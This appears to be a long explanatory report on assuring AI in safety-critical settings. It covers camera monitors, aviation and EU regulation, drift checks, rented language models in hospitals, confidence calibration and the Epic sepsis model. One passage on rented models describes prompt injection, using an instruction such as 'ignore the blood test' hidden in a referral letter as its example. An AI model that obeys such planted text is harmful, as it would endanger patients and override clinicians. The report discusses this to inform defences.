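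The monitor did much worse on unusual images. With the same threshold, the team tested it on cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and pictures of bad weather. On average, the detector found 34.2% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, up from only 29.1% without the monitor. In bad weather, which matters most for a car, the share rose from 66.1% to 71.4%, so the detector still missed 29% of the people in accepted images. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85% for both familiar and novel images, which its own results contradict.

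The paper also does not report coverage, the share of pictures the monitor accepts. All these figures concern only accepted pictures, and a monitor that rejected two-thirds of all pictures would leave the car without a usable camera most of the time. The team did not measure the delay from running a second large network either, but suggests checking only some of the frames. If a car films 30 frames a second and checks every tenth, a warning may come a third of a second late, which is a quarter of the 1.3 seconds available at 50 km/h.

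### Testing the safeguards

Valentin (2022) made an earlier attempt to turn such safeguards into tests for aviation in a master's thesis, *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*. His example was a network that estimates an aircraft's position and angle on a runway from a camera picture. He examined uncertainty estimates, detection of unfamiliar inputs, deliberate attacks and feature collapse, where a network gives an unfamiliar picture nearly the same internal features as a familiar one. A detector that relies on those features can't tell the two pictures apart.

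Valentin wrote many of his checks as short programs, so the developer and the assessor can both run them and get the same result. One program withholds certain combinations of conditions from training and then tests the model on them. For instance, the model might train on pictures taken at night and pictures taken in rain, but never on pictures taken in rain at night. Valentin asks whether such a picture should count as unfamiliar even if the model handles it well. Someone has to decide this before the test, because the answer determines whether an alarm counts as a success or a false alarm.

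The pedestrian camera's maker needs two further tests, because no single test covers the whole chain. In the first, on a test track, engineers delete the camera's detection of a dummy and check that the radar and brakes still stop the car. They can repeat this as often as they like, and if the car stops in 29 out of 29 varied trials, they can be 95% confident that this part of the chain works at least 90% of the time.

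However, deleting a detection doesn't show whether the monitor would have caught a real miss. Testing that requires real misses, and a better camera produces fewer of them, which makes it harder to show that its monitor works. Collecting 29 misses would take about 29,000 encounters if the camera misses 1 in 1,000, and about 290,000 if it misses 1 in 10,000. The maker can collect misses faster in difficult conditions, such as low sun, but those may be easier or harder for the monitor to catch than misses on a clear day.

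### Whether a person can take over

Many designs rely on a person as the last fallback. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA warned that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and advised authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations.

EASA's Concept Paper describes how this role can fail. People may act on a wrong output because they trust the system (an error of commission) or leave a task undone because they believe the system is doing it (an error of omission). EASA expects errors of commission to become more likely as systems take on more of the work.

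A better camera can even make the car more dangerous. Suppose that a driver passes 20 pedestrians a day. A camera that misses 1 in 200 pedestrians misses one every ten days, so the driver stays alert and corrects, say, 95% of the misses. That leaves 1 uncorrected miss for every 4,000 pedestrians. A better camera misses only 1 in 1,000, or one every fifty days. If the driver then pays less attention and corrects only half of the misses, 1 in 2,000 remains uncorrected, which is twice as many as before. The percentages for the driver are invented, but the example shows why testing the camera alone can't establish how safe the car is with a driver supervising it.

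Time is the other difficulty. Under Objectives HF-31 to HF-33, EASA wants a system to diagnose its failure, inform the user, propose a solution and help carry it out. The user should learn what went wrong, why, and how it affects the output. A pilot at cruising altitude may have time for this, but a driver with 1.3 seconds does not, so in town traffic the car would have to brake before explaining the failure.

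*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act for making the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, or over-reliance on the system, although the system's design and the setting in which people use it also cause the bias. A hospital, for example, decides how many scans a doctor has to read in an hour. The analysis also considers the duty hard to enforce, because an inspector can check whether the manual contains a warning about automation bias but can't easily check whether a tired doctor remembers it.

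Testing what people do would be more useful. The carmaker could ask volunteers to drive for an uneventful hour on a closed track or in a simulator, and then have the camera miss a dummy without warning. It might require that at least 95% of drivers stop in time. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 59 drivers, all of whom would have to stop in time. Each could take part only once, because a driver who has experienced one failure will be watching for the next. An hour is far shorter than the months of reliable service that make real drivers careless, so the result would probably be too favourable. A failed test would still be strong evidence against the design.

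The Level 3 systems in EASA's proposed Issue 03 may not have this fallback. Their backup has to work on its own, at least until a remote operator can respond.

### When performance declines slowly

A monitor that looks for sudden errors may miss a gradual decline, known as drift. The simplest sign is a change in the inputs. To measure it, the maker of the pedestrian camera can divide a condition such as light into groups and compare each group's share in the original data, e, with its share now, a. One common measure is the population stability index:

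PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) · ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Suppose the original pictures were 90% daylight, 8% dusk and 2% night, and the shares are now 70%, 25% and 5%. The index is 0.27. A rule of thumb from credit scoring treats anything above 0.25 as a large shift, but that threshold isn't based on the risk of hitting a pedestrian. The camera may work just as well at dusk. It may also get worse while the index stays at zero, for instance if the lighting shares stay the same but more people ride electric scooters.

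To measure performance itself, the maker needs correct answers, and these often arrive late or never. In eye screening, patients the system flags go to a specialist, so the clinic soon learns about false alarms. Patients the system clears go home, and if one of them has the disease, the clinic may find out only after the patient's sight has deteriorated, or may never find out.

A clinic can detect a drop in its screening system's sensitivity by sending a random sample of cleared patients to a specialist. Suppose it screens 1,000 people a month, 200 of whom have the disease, and the system has a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 90%. The system clears 746 people, of whom 26 (3.5%) have the disease. If the sensitivity drops to 75%, it clears 770 people, of whom 50 (6.5%) have the disease. The clinic would need to examine about 300 cleared patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the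 drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If it examines one in ten, that takes about four months, during which the system would miss nearly 100 more people than it would have at 87% sensitivity.

A car can record indirect signs that its camera has missed a pedestrian, such as the driver braking hard when the camera detects nobody, or the radar detecting someone the camera doesn't. Under Objective EXP-09, EASA asks for records detailed enough to show when each deviation happened, how severe it was, and any long-term trends. The applicant should use these records for a continuous safety assessment, which could include checking whether the inputs have drifted from the original assumptions. The organisation chooses the safety metrics, and EASA doesn't specify how much drift would require the organisation to withdraw the system.

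### The monitoring duty in the AI Act

*Article 72* of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on performance throughout the system's life. The data must let the provider evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and robustness. Unlike most of the guidance, the article sets a clear test condition, because the data must describe real use. It does not specify a metric, sample size or interval between checks, and the threshold is again the "appropriate" level in Article 15.

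According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, the original Act required the Commission to adopt a template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026, with a list of what they must contain. This would have made the plans easier to compare. The Digital Omnibus proposed dropping the harmonised plan and giving providers more flexibility.

The monitoring duty's starting date is less clear than those of the Act's other high-risk duties. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology law, lists the duty as applicable since 2 August 2026 for products in Section A of Annex I, which other EU laws already regulate. However, its *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* also mentions a grace period. Even where the duty applies, it will have limited effect at first, because the accuracy and robustness requirements that providers must check against start later.

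### Updating the system

Frueh reports that Dietterich describes an outer loop around the learned component for fixing problems that monitoring reveals. The organisation detects something new, collects data on it, retrains the model and validates the system again. The regulator then has to decide whether the new version needs new approval. EASA says this may require new criteria for classifying changes to an approved design.

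In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan when it applies to the FDA to sell a medical device. The plan describes which changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one and how the changes could affect the device's risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For an eye-screening system, the plan might allow retraining for a new model of camera, provided that the lower limit of the confidence interval for sensitivity stays above 82% in a new study. That threshold would be agreed in advance, much like the one in the IDx-DR trial.

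A badly written plan could let the device get worse with each update. If the plan allows each version to be up to one percentage point less sensitive than the last, sensitivity could fall from 87% to 77% over ten updates without breaching the plan. The manufacturer should therefore compare every update with a fixed threshold, use test data that no earlier version has influenced, and keep the previous version ready in case the new one fails in use.

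## Applying the guidance to general-purpose language models

Most of the guidance is written for developers who know the training data and the task. The maker of a pedestrian-detection camera, for example, chooses the training photographs, trains a network for one task and decides when to change it. A hospital that wants software to suggest diagnoses from doctors' notes may control none of this if it rents a large language model. The supplier has already trained the model on vast amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one), and the hospital tells it what to do in a written prompt. Other customers use the same model to draft contracts or write code. The hospital therefore has to work out how much of each check it can still carry out.

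### The five checks on a rented model

Suppliers rarely let customers inspect the training data, so the hospital can't show that the data cover its patients, as EASA's data objectives would require. It can still check for overfitting through external validation, by running the finished model on the hospital's own past cases with confirmed diagnoses. Many detectors for unfamiliar inputs also need the training data, but the hospital can compare each new patient with its test cases instead. An alarm then means that nobody has tested the model on patients like this one.

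External validation fails if the answers were in the model's training text. Suppose a model has trained on the answers to half the questions in a public exam set, and gets 98% of those right but only 80% of new ones. It scores 89% on the set, which overstates its 80% accuracy on new questions. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on 34 diagnostic puzzles that a medical journal published between May 2020 and September 2026, among other questions. The model's knowledge ends in April 2026, so its training text may contain the solutions to many of the puzzles. A hospital validating this model should use unpublished cases from after April 2026 and forbid the supplier to train on them.

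An operational design domain (ODD) is hard to define when doctors can type anything. Ordinary software can narrow the inputs, for instance to notes in a fixed format about adults with chest pain. Within those limits, the hospital can test robustness by changing words in the notes rather than pixels in an image. A spelling mistake should not change the diagnosis, but a potassium reading of 7 instead of 4 probably should. Formally proving robustness is not feasible, since verification tools have difficulty even with much smaller networks.

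The hospital can't rely on the model to flag questions it can't answer. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho included 162 exam questions for which the correct choice was "I don't know or cannot answer", and GPT-6 Sol chose it for only 14 of them. The model may also follow instructions that someone has hidden in the notes, such as "ignore the blood test" in a referral letter. This attack is called prompt injection. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) therefore proposes that software outside the model decide which actions the model may take.

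Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a model can give two different diagnoses for the same note. If it gives a dangerous answer to a particular note 5% of the time, a single run has a 95% chance of missing the problem, and it takes 59 runs to reduce that chance to 5%. The repeatability studies that the FDA suggests are therefore more useful for language models than for many other devices. Customers can often turn the randomness down, but the model then repeats any wrong answer on every run.

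Supplier updates affect all five checks, because test results apply only to the version tested. Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, a study of air traffic instructions, warn that the model behind a supplier's product name may change. The hospital needs a contract that fixes the version, and it should repeat its tests before accepting a new one. If it tested each new version on 200 secret cases and rejected any that made 16 or more errors, it would catch a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10% about 85% of the time.

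The fallback changes least, because it doesn't depend on how the model works. Doctors can diagnose patients without the model as long as they stay in practice. Knowing when to ignore the model's answer is harder, and a reliable confidence figure would help the hospital with that.

### Whether confidence predicts errors

A user can prompt the model for a number, known as its stated confidence. Alternatively, software can compute a confidence figure, usually from the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of its answer.

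*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared models' stated confidence with the probability they assigned to their chosen answer letter. Nine models from 2024 answered 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence, which was close to guessing for several models, and 0.71 to 0.87 for the probability of the chosen letter.

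Not every customer can use token probabilities, though. Bentegeac and colleagues left out the Claude and Gemini models because their suppliers didn't provide these probabilities, and Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho got only incomplete ones for GPT-6 Sol. The method also works less well for free text. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) describes a wrong diagnosis of "anticholinergic toxicity", which the model wrote as five tokens. The first was uncertain, but the others were almost entirely predictable from it, so the average was still high, at 0.754. Asking several times and looking for disagreement can also fail, because a model whose training text mentions flu far more often than a rare disease may answer "flu" every time.

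Newer models state their confidence more accurately. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 exam questions each. The expected calibration error was 0.127 for GPT-4o, 0.063 for GPT-5 and 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The error also ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. But with only 100 questions per specialty, even a perfectly calibrated model could easily get an error of about 0.04 by chance.

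GPT-6 Sol, which is newer still, answered 237 of 1,373 exam questions wrongly, and it gave 180 of those wrong answers a 90% or higher probability of being correct. If the hospital sent every answer below 90% to a specialist, it would refer 93 questions and catch 57 errors. That is an efficient use of the specialist's time, but 14.1% of the remaining answers would still be wrong, compared with 17.3% of all answers without referral. Accepting only about the most confident half of the answers would reduce the error rate among them to 5.8%. The stated probabilities therefore rank the answers fairly well, but a stated 90% is not a reliable estimate of the chance that an answer is correct.

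Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho also tested Jev, a model that can't write text and only assigns probabilities to the options it receives. Its probabilities were better calibrated on the exam questions, but the error rate above the same 90% threshold varied widely between tests:

| Test | GPT-6 Sol: answers at 90% or more | Errors among them | Jev: answers at 90% or more | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
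| Exam questions, some altered to have no valid answer | 93.2% | 14.1% | 52.9% | 6.6% |
| Questions about research abstracts | 74.2% | 14.0% | 76.8% | 12.2% |
| Difficult published cases | 71.1% | 8.9% | 17.3% | 24.1% |

On another set of exam questions, *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) found an error rate of only 1.7% for Jev at this threshold. A hospital that relied on that result could badly underestimate how often Jev is wrong on difficult cases. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho ran each test only once and call their findings preliminary, but the gap between 1.7% and 24.1% is too large to be due to chance.

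Studies of other medical tasks disagree on how well models' confidence tracks their accuracy. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), three models gave their first diagnosis nearly the same confidence whether dermatologists found the case easy or hard. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* reports a correlation between confidence and accuracy of at most 0.12. *A comparative study of four large language models in treatment decision-making* found a strong correlation for GPT-5 on real hip cases, but not for the other models. GPT-5 also reached an AUROC of 0.92 in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), but that test had only 135 trials and the model made few errors.

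In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) tested conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers, on two small, freely available models. The sets included the right answer at a rate within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings. But to include it 90% of the time, the better model's sets had to contain 63% of the options on English questions, and two or three possible answers out of four tell a doctor little.

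All these methods treat every error as equally serious.

### High scores that hide dangerous errors

A controller might tell a pilot by radio to descend to flight level 240, about 24,000 feet. A language model that converts the instruction into data for other software could get the aircraft and the action right but record the flight level as 250. An ordinary score counts this as one error among several correct items.

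Chang and colleagues tested eight models on 500 instructions from American and European air traffic, which five controllers had labelled. To set the weights w, 40 controllers from China, Singapore and India rated how serious it would be to miss or misunderstand each kind of information. The score for an action is

score = exp[ Σ wᵢ · ln(mᵢ + 0.00001) / Σ wᵢ ]

where mᵢ is 1 if the model got item i right and 0 if it did not. Suppose that the call sign is right, the altitude is wrong and both have the same weight. An ordinary average gives 0.5, but this score is about 0.003, because correct items can't make up for a serious error. In the team's own example, recording level 250 instead of 240 reduces a weighted average only to 0.68 but reduces the new score to 0.02.

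| Model and prompt, April and May 2026 | Conventional score (F1) | Consequence-aware score | Instructions entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, short prompt | 0.74 | 0.54 | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, short prompt | 0.67 | 0.49 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, prompt with rules and examples | 0.77 | 0.71 | 61% |

The first and last rows differ little on the conventional score but a lot on the other two. On 200 outputs, the new score also correlated better with controllers' judgement of what was acceptable (0.68 against 0.44). However, the last column overstates the danger because the model had to mark exactly the right words, and many of the errors in headings left the number intact but attached it to a neighbouring phrase.

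A second task was to judge whether a pilot had repeated an instruction correctly. Of 1,000 examples, 700 contained a potentially dangerous error. GPT-4o-mini rated 459 of these errors as less serious than they were, while Qwen-Plus underrated only 49, although the two models had almost the same consequence-aware score on the first task. An assessor therefore can't infer how well a model will do on one task from its score on the other. A low number of underrated errors doesn't show that a model judges replies well either, since a model that rated every reply extremely dangerous would underrate none.

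*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same group, tested models on 1,000 transmissions from ground control at Singapore's Changi Airport. Gemini 3 Pro had a conventional score of 0.86, but it got the action and every critical detail right in only 26% of transmissions. Several models correctly identified fewer than one in five runways. Runways made up only 68 of the 4,779 labelled items, so these errors were easy to overlook in an overall score.

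Those results came from clean transcripts. When the team gave GPT-4o-mini text produced by speech recognition, the share of entirely correct results fell from 16% to zero. The models in both studies are no longer the newest, and better prompts or extra training helped considerably in the later study. An applicant with a newer model would still have to report altitude and runway errors separately.

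### What the authorities advise

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published advice on using AI in operational technology, the computer systems that control power stations, dams and other physical processes. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) says that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can hallucinate, or produce plausible but false information. This statement appears in a table of risks, and following the document is voluntary.

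The agencies place language models mainly in a company's business networks, where the models can work on data that the plant sends out, and advise against giving AI systems permanent access to the plant's own network. They also want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to set their own thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. They want suppliers to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice.

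Issue 03 would widen EASA's guidance, but a language model rented from a vendor fits the existing objectives badly. The applicant would have to trace and describe data it has never seen. An unannounced update to the model would also defeat the purpose of EASA's ban on learning during operation. EASA's example of failing speech recognition shows that it does expect pilots to talk to AI systems. However, it does not accept learned components at the two strictest assurance levels, which keeps language models out of the most critical functions for now.

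Under the FDA's general draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, a company that builds a diagnostic device around a rented model would itself have to provide the performance evidence, however little the model's supplier reveals. A predetermined change control plan wouldn't cover the supplier's updates, because the company can't describe them in advance.

### Keep them out, or use them with checks

The argument for keeping language models out of safety functions is that there is too little evidence about their rare errors. A hospital can show that a model is right on 95% of the hospital's own cases, but it can't show that the errors in the other 5% are harmless, and it can't examine the training data for gaps. Having a person check the model's answers may not help enough. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much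 they should. Months of good answers make a doctor trust the model more, although they are little evidence of how it handles rare cases. CISA and its partners also advise operators to consider whether an established technology would do the job before using AI.

Supporters of bounded use can reply that the fair comparison is with current practice, which also has errors. Suppose pilots repeat 10 in 1,000 instructions wrongly and the controller notices 8 of them. A tool that independently flags half of all wrong replies would catch one of the other two. It would not give instructions or control any aircraft.

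The benefit depends on how the controller reacts. If the tool also flags 5% of correct replies, it produces about 50 false alarms per 1,000 instructions. A controller who became distracted or came to rely on the tool might notice only 6 of the 10 errors. The tool would catch 2 of the other 4, for a total of 8, and there would be no benefit. These figures are invented, but a trial with working controllers could measure the real ones. Chang and colleagues don't consider any of the models they tested ready for live use, and recommend combining better models with independent cross-checks and human review.

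Kasneci and Kasneci propose matching the safeguards to the risk. Software could carry out low-risk actions automatically, a person would confirm medium-risk ones after seeing the evidence, and high-risk ones would need independent verification. Their article is a perspective piece and doesn't test the scheme. The scheme is compatible with much of what CISA and its partners advise, since both allow low-risk uses and neither lets the model authorise a dangerous action alone.

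The guidance is harder to apply when a person makes the decision but relies on what the model has written. For example, an engineer may ask a model to summarize a hundred maintenance reports and then use the summary to decide whether a boiler is safe to run. If the summary leaves out a faulty relief valve, the engineer may wrongly conclude that the boiler is safe. A sensible rule would treat such a summary as part of the safety function and require a separate search of the reports for every mention of a safety device.

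Bounded use is easiest to justify where checking an answer is simpler than producing it. If a language model reads the drug and dose from a hospital letter, ordinary pharmacy software can compare the dose with the maximum for that drug. This check would stop a tenfold overdose but not a plausible dose of the wrong drug, so a pharmacist would still have to compare the drug's name with the letter.

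## How far medical AI meets the guidance

Guidance and practice are easiest to compare in medicine, because the FDA publishes a summary for most AI devices it authorizes, and hospitals know what happened to their patients. Nearly all these devices use the agency's 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but not to test it on new patients first. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) warns that gaps in the evidence can therefore pass from one device to the next.

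### What the public summaries contain

*Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest audit so far. It compares 1,105 FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025 with FUTURE-AI, an international guideline with six principles for trustworthy AI in healthcare. The team searched the summaries by computer for words such as "robustness", "bias" and "traceability". Seven researchers then read the passages and decided whether each contained real evidence or only mentioned the word. They also checked summaries in which the search had found nothing.

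The team excluded 586 summaries because they contained no relevant evidence. Of the remaining 519, 128 (24.7%) had no evidence for any principle, and none had evidence for all six. The 24.7% figure understates the problem, because 714 of all 1,105 summaries (65%) had no evidence for any principle when the excluded ones are counted.

| Principle | Examples of what counted as evidence | Share of the 519 summaries | Share of all 1,105 |
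|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Stress tests, uncertainty estimates, repeated measurements | 57.6% | 27% |
| Universality | Tests at several hospitals or on outside data | 33.5% | 16% |
| Usability | Tests with clinicians | 26.2% | 12% |
| Fairness | Separate results for patient subgroups | 25.0% | 12% |
| Traceability | Records of data and model versions, continuous evaluation | 8.3% | 4% |
| Explainability | Highlighted image regions | 3.5% | 2% |

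These principles only partly match the five checks. Universality comes closest to a check for overfitting, since it covers external validation. Robustness had the best result, but any one of several kinds of evidence was enough. Most of that evidence concerned repeatability and reproducibility, which don't show whether the answers are right.

As manufacturers reported subgroup results more often, the share of summaries with evidence of fairness rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025. The share with evidence of usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2% over the same period. The odds that a summary covered at least three principles hardly changed, so the principles that the FDA and its partners issued in 2021 have had little visible effect overall on what manufacturers publish.

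*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* audited 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Only 53% of their summaries described the design of a study, 47% gave the number of participants, and fewer than 5% gave the participants' demographic characteristics. The median number of participants, where reported, was 300. If 30 of 300 patients have the disease and the device finds 27 of them, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 98%. The audit found six randomised trials.

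### Whether missing evidence means missing tests

Manufacturers can object that a public summary may omit tests that the FDA's reviewers see in the confidential file. Salih and colleagues accept this and say that missing evidence doesn't prove that a device breaks a principle.

The objection has less force for clinical studies. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* audited 903 devices approved up to August 2024 and found that about a quarter had documents explicitly stating that nobody had conducted a clinical performance study. A later study of the same devices found that 505 had a clinical study, 218 had none, and the documents for the other 180 didn't state whether they had one. Even if all 180 had unreported studies, 24% of the devices would still lack one. Their makers may have tested them in other ways, such as on a bench, but few devices have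 had a trial comparable to IDx-DR's.

The audits are also good evidence of what a buyer can find out. To judge whether a device works on patients like its own, a hospital needs to know where the manufacturer tested it. In the audit of 691 devices, only 18% of the summaries gave the location. If the FDA has seen more information, that may be a reason to trust the clearance, but it doesn't help the hospital judge whether its patients resemble those in the test.

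### Uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs

There seems to be no audit of how cleared devices handle uncertainty or out-of-distribution inputs. Salih and colleagues count uncertainty estimates as one form of robustness and have no category for unfamiliar inputs. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* (2026), a review of published articles, says that developers mostly validate medical AI on data that resemble the training data. Research on chemical sensors, a related type of device, has a similar gap. In *Artificial Intelligence in Electrochemical Sensing*, a review of AI for these sensors, 111 of 133 studies gave a single value for each measurement without indicating its uncertainty.

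The most detailed figures come from a preprint, *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Günalp, 2026), which reviews 78 studies of software that recognises the standard views in pregnancy scans. Only 27 studies (35%) tested the model on data from a centre that had not supplied training data, and accuracy then fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points. Nineteen studies measured calibration. The median calibration error was 0.08 on familiar data and 0.17 when conditions changed, such as when the scanner came from another manufacturer. Twelve studies corresponded to regulated devices, and four of these published the calibration and selective-prediction results that the device's use required.

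These numbers deserve little weight, because the preprint's citations don't always support its claims. It reports six prospective studies in clinics, but the works cited for this include an introductory article, a review of earlier research, and a paper on explaining image classifiers. If the other studies were classified as loosely, the percentages could be well off. The preprint also covers only studies that used a method for explaining predictions or estimating uncertainty, so the share that measured calibration may be even lower in the field as a whole.

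### The Epic sepsis model

A warning system for sepsis is the best-documented example of what happens to patients when a check is missing, which audits of documents can't show. In sepsis, a severe reaction to an infection causes organs to begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often find sepsis hard to recognise in time.

Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that more than half of US hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from their record. The model is a form of logistic regression, which calculates a weighted sum of the patient's data and converts it into a risk. Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The software calculates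 a new score every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chose. By 2021, 170 customers with hundreds of hospitals used the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

In its own documents, Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in the University of Michigan's hospital system between December 2018 and October 2019. They found an AUROC of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64).

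The hospital had set its threshold at a score of 6, within the range Epic recommended. For every 1,000 stays, the results were roughly as follows:

- 66 patients developed sepsis.
- The model raised an alert for 181 patients, and 22 of them had sepsis.
- It missed the other 44 patients with sepsis.
- About 5 of the 22 had not received antibiotics in time, so an alert might have changed their treatment.

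Staff would have had to examine about 36 patients for each one whom the alert might have helped. The model caught 183 patients whom doctors had missed, which is 7% of all 2,552 patients with sepsis, including those whom doctors treated promptly. Some press reports misread this as 7% of the patients whom doctors had missed.

### Why Epic's figure was higher

One reason is that Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the 2021 study, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic also dated the start of sepsis to when a doctor intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out scores from after a doctor had intervened. Singh said Epic's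 analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals and patients.

Including antibiotics among the model's inputs made this worse. When a doctor suspects sepsis and prescribes them, this information leaks into the model and can raise the score, but the doctor no longer needs a warning. Another Michigan study, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found that the model couldn't tell high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment.

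Epic disputed the 2021 findings. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes the company as saying the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which suits a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms and so suit ordinary ward staff. Epic also said hospitals need to tune the model before use, and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

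The choice of threshold can't explain the gap between an AUROC of 0.63 and one of 0.76, because the AUROC covers every possible threshold. A higher threshold would also have increased the share of sepsis patients the model missed, which was already 67%. The point about tuning is stronger, since a model developed at three health systems may well need adjusting for a fourth. If it does, Epic's published figures were a poor guide to how the model would perform for a new customer before any adjustment.

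Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* puts the AUROCs from outside evaluations of the first model between 0.47 and 0.83, so the model reached Epic's range in some places. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A good warning system would be especially useful in those hospitals.

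### The check that would have exposed the gap

External validation would have revealed the problem before any nurse saw an alert. A hospital could have recorded the model's scores without showing them to staff, then compared them with what happened to the patients. Two weeks of scores would have been enough at the Michigan hospitals, which had about eight sepsis cases a day. With 100 cases among 1,500 stays, the 95% confidence interval around an AUROC of 0.63 runs from about 0.57 to 0.69, which excludes even the lowest figure that Epic reported.

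But the validation would have worked only with the right definitions. A hospital that defined sepsis by Epic's billing codes and start times might have confirmed Epic's figure on its own patients. The test plan has to state the alert's purpose, which here is to warn staff before they suspect sepsis, and exclude any score that comes too late for that. The 2021 medical-device principles suggest a similar approach by recommending tests under clinically relevant conditions.

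### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that had all made this adjustment. They chose the threshold at each site so that the model flagged 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

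| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to flag 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | Cases flagged if those left out count as missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% | 51% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% | 48% |

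The new model beat the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old model had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, close to what the outside researchers found. The new model still performed fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test.

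Most alerts are still false. At MetroHealth, which had the highest AUROC, four out of five flagged patients did not have sepsis, because fewer than 2 patients in 100 developed it. The thresholds also differ too much for hospitals to copy them from one another. If Michigan raised its threshold from 14 to Emory's 37, it would flag far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

The last two columns of the table cover patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving, before the laboratory had reported a blood count. The researchers left these patients out because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that hour if there is no blood count. This is a fair test of the model as Epic intends it to work, but the model gives no usable warning for these patients, who made up almost a third of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Doctors may recognise many of them anyway, since they are already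 ill when they arrive.

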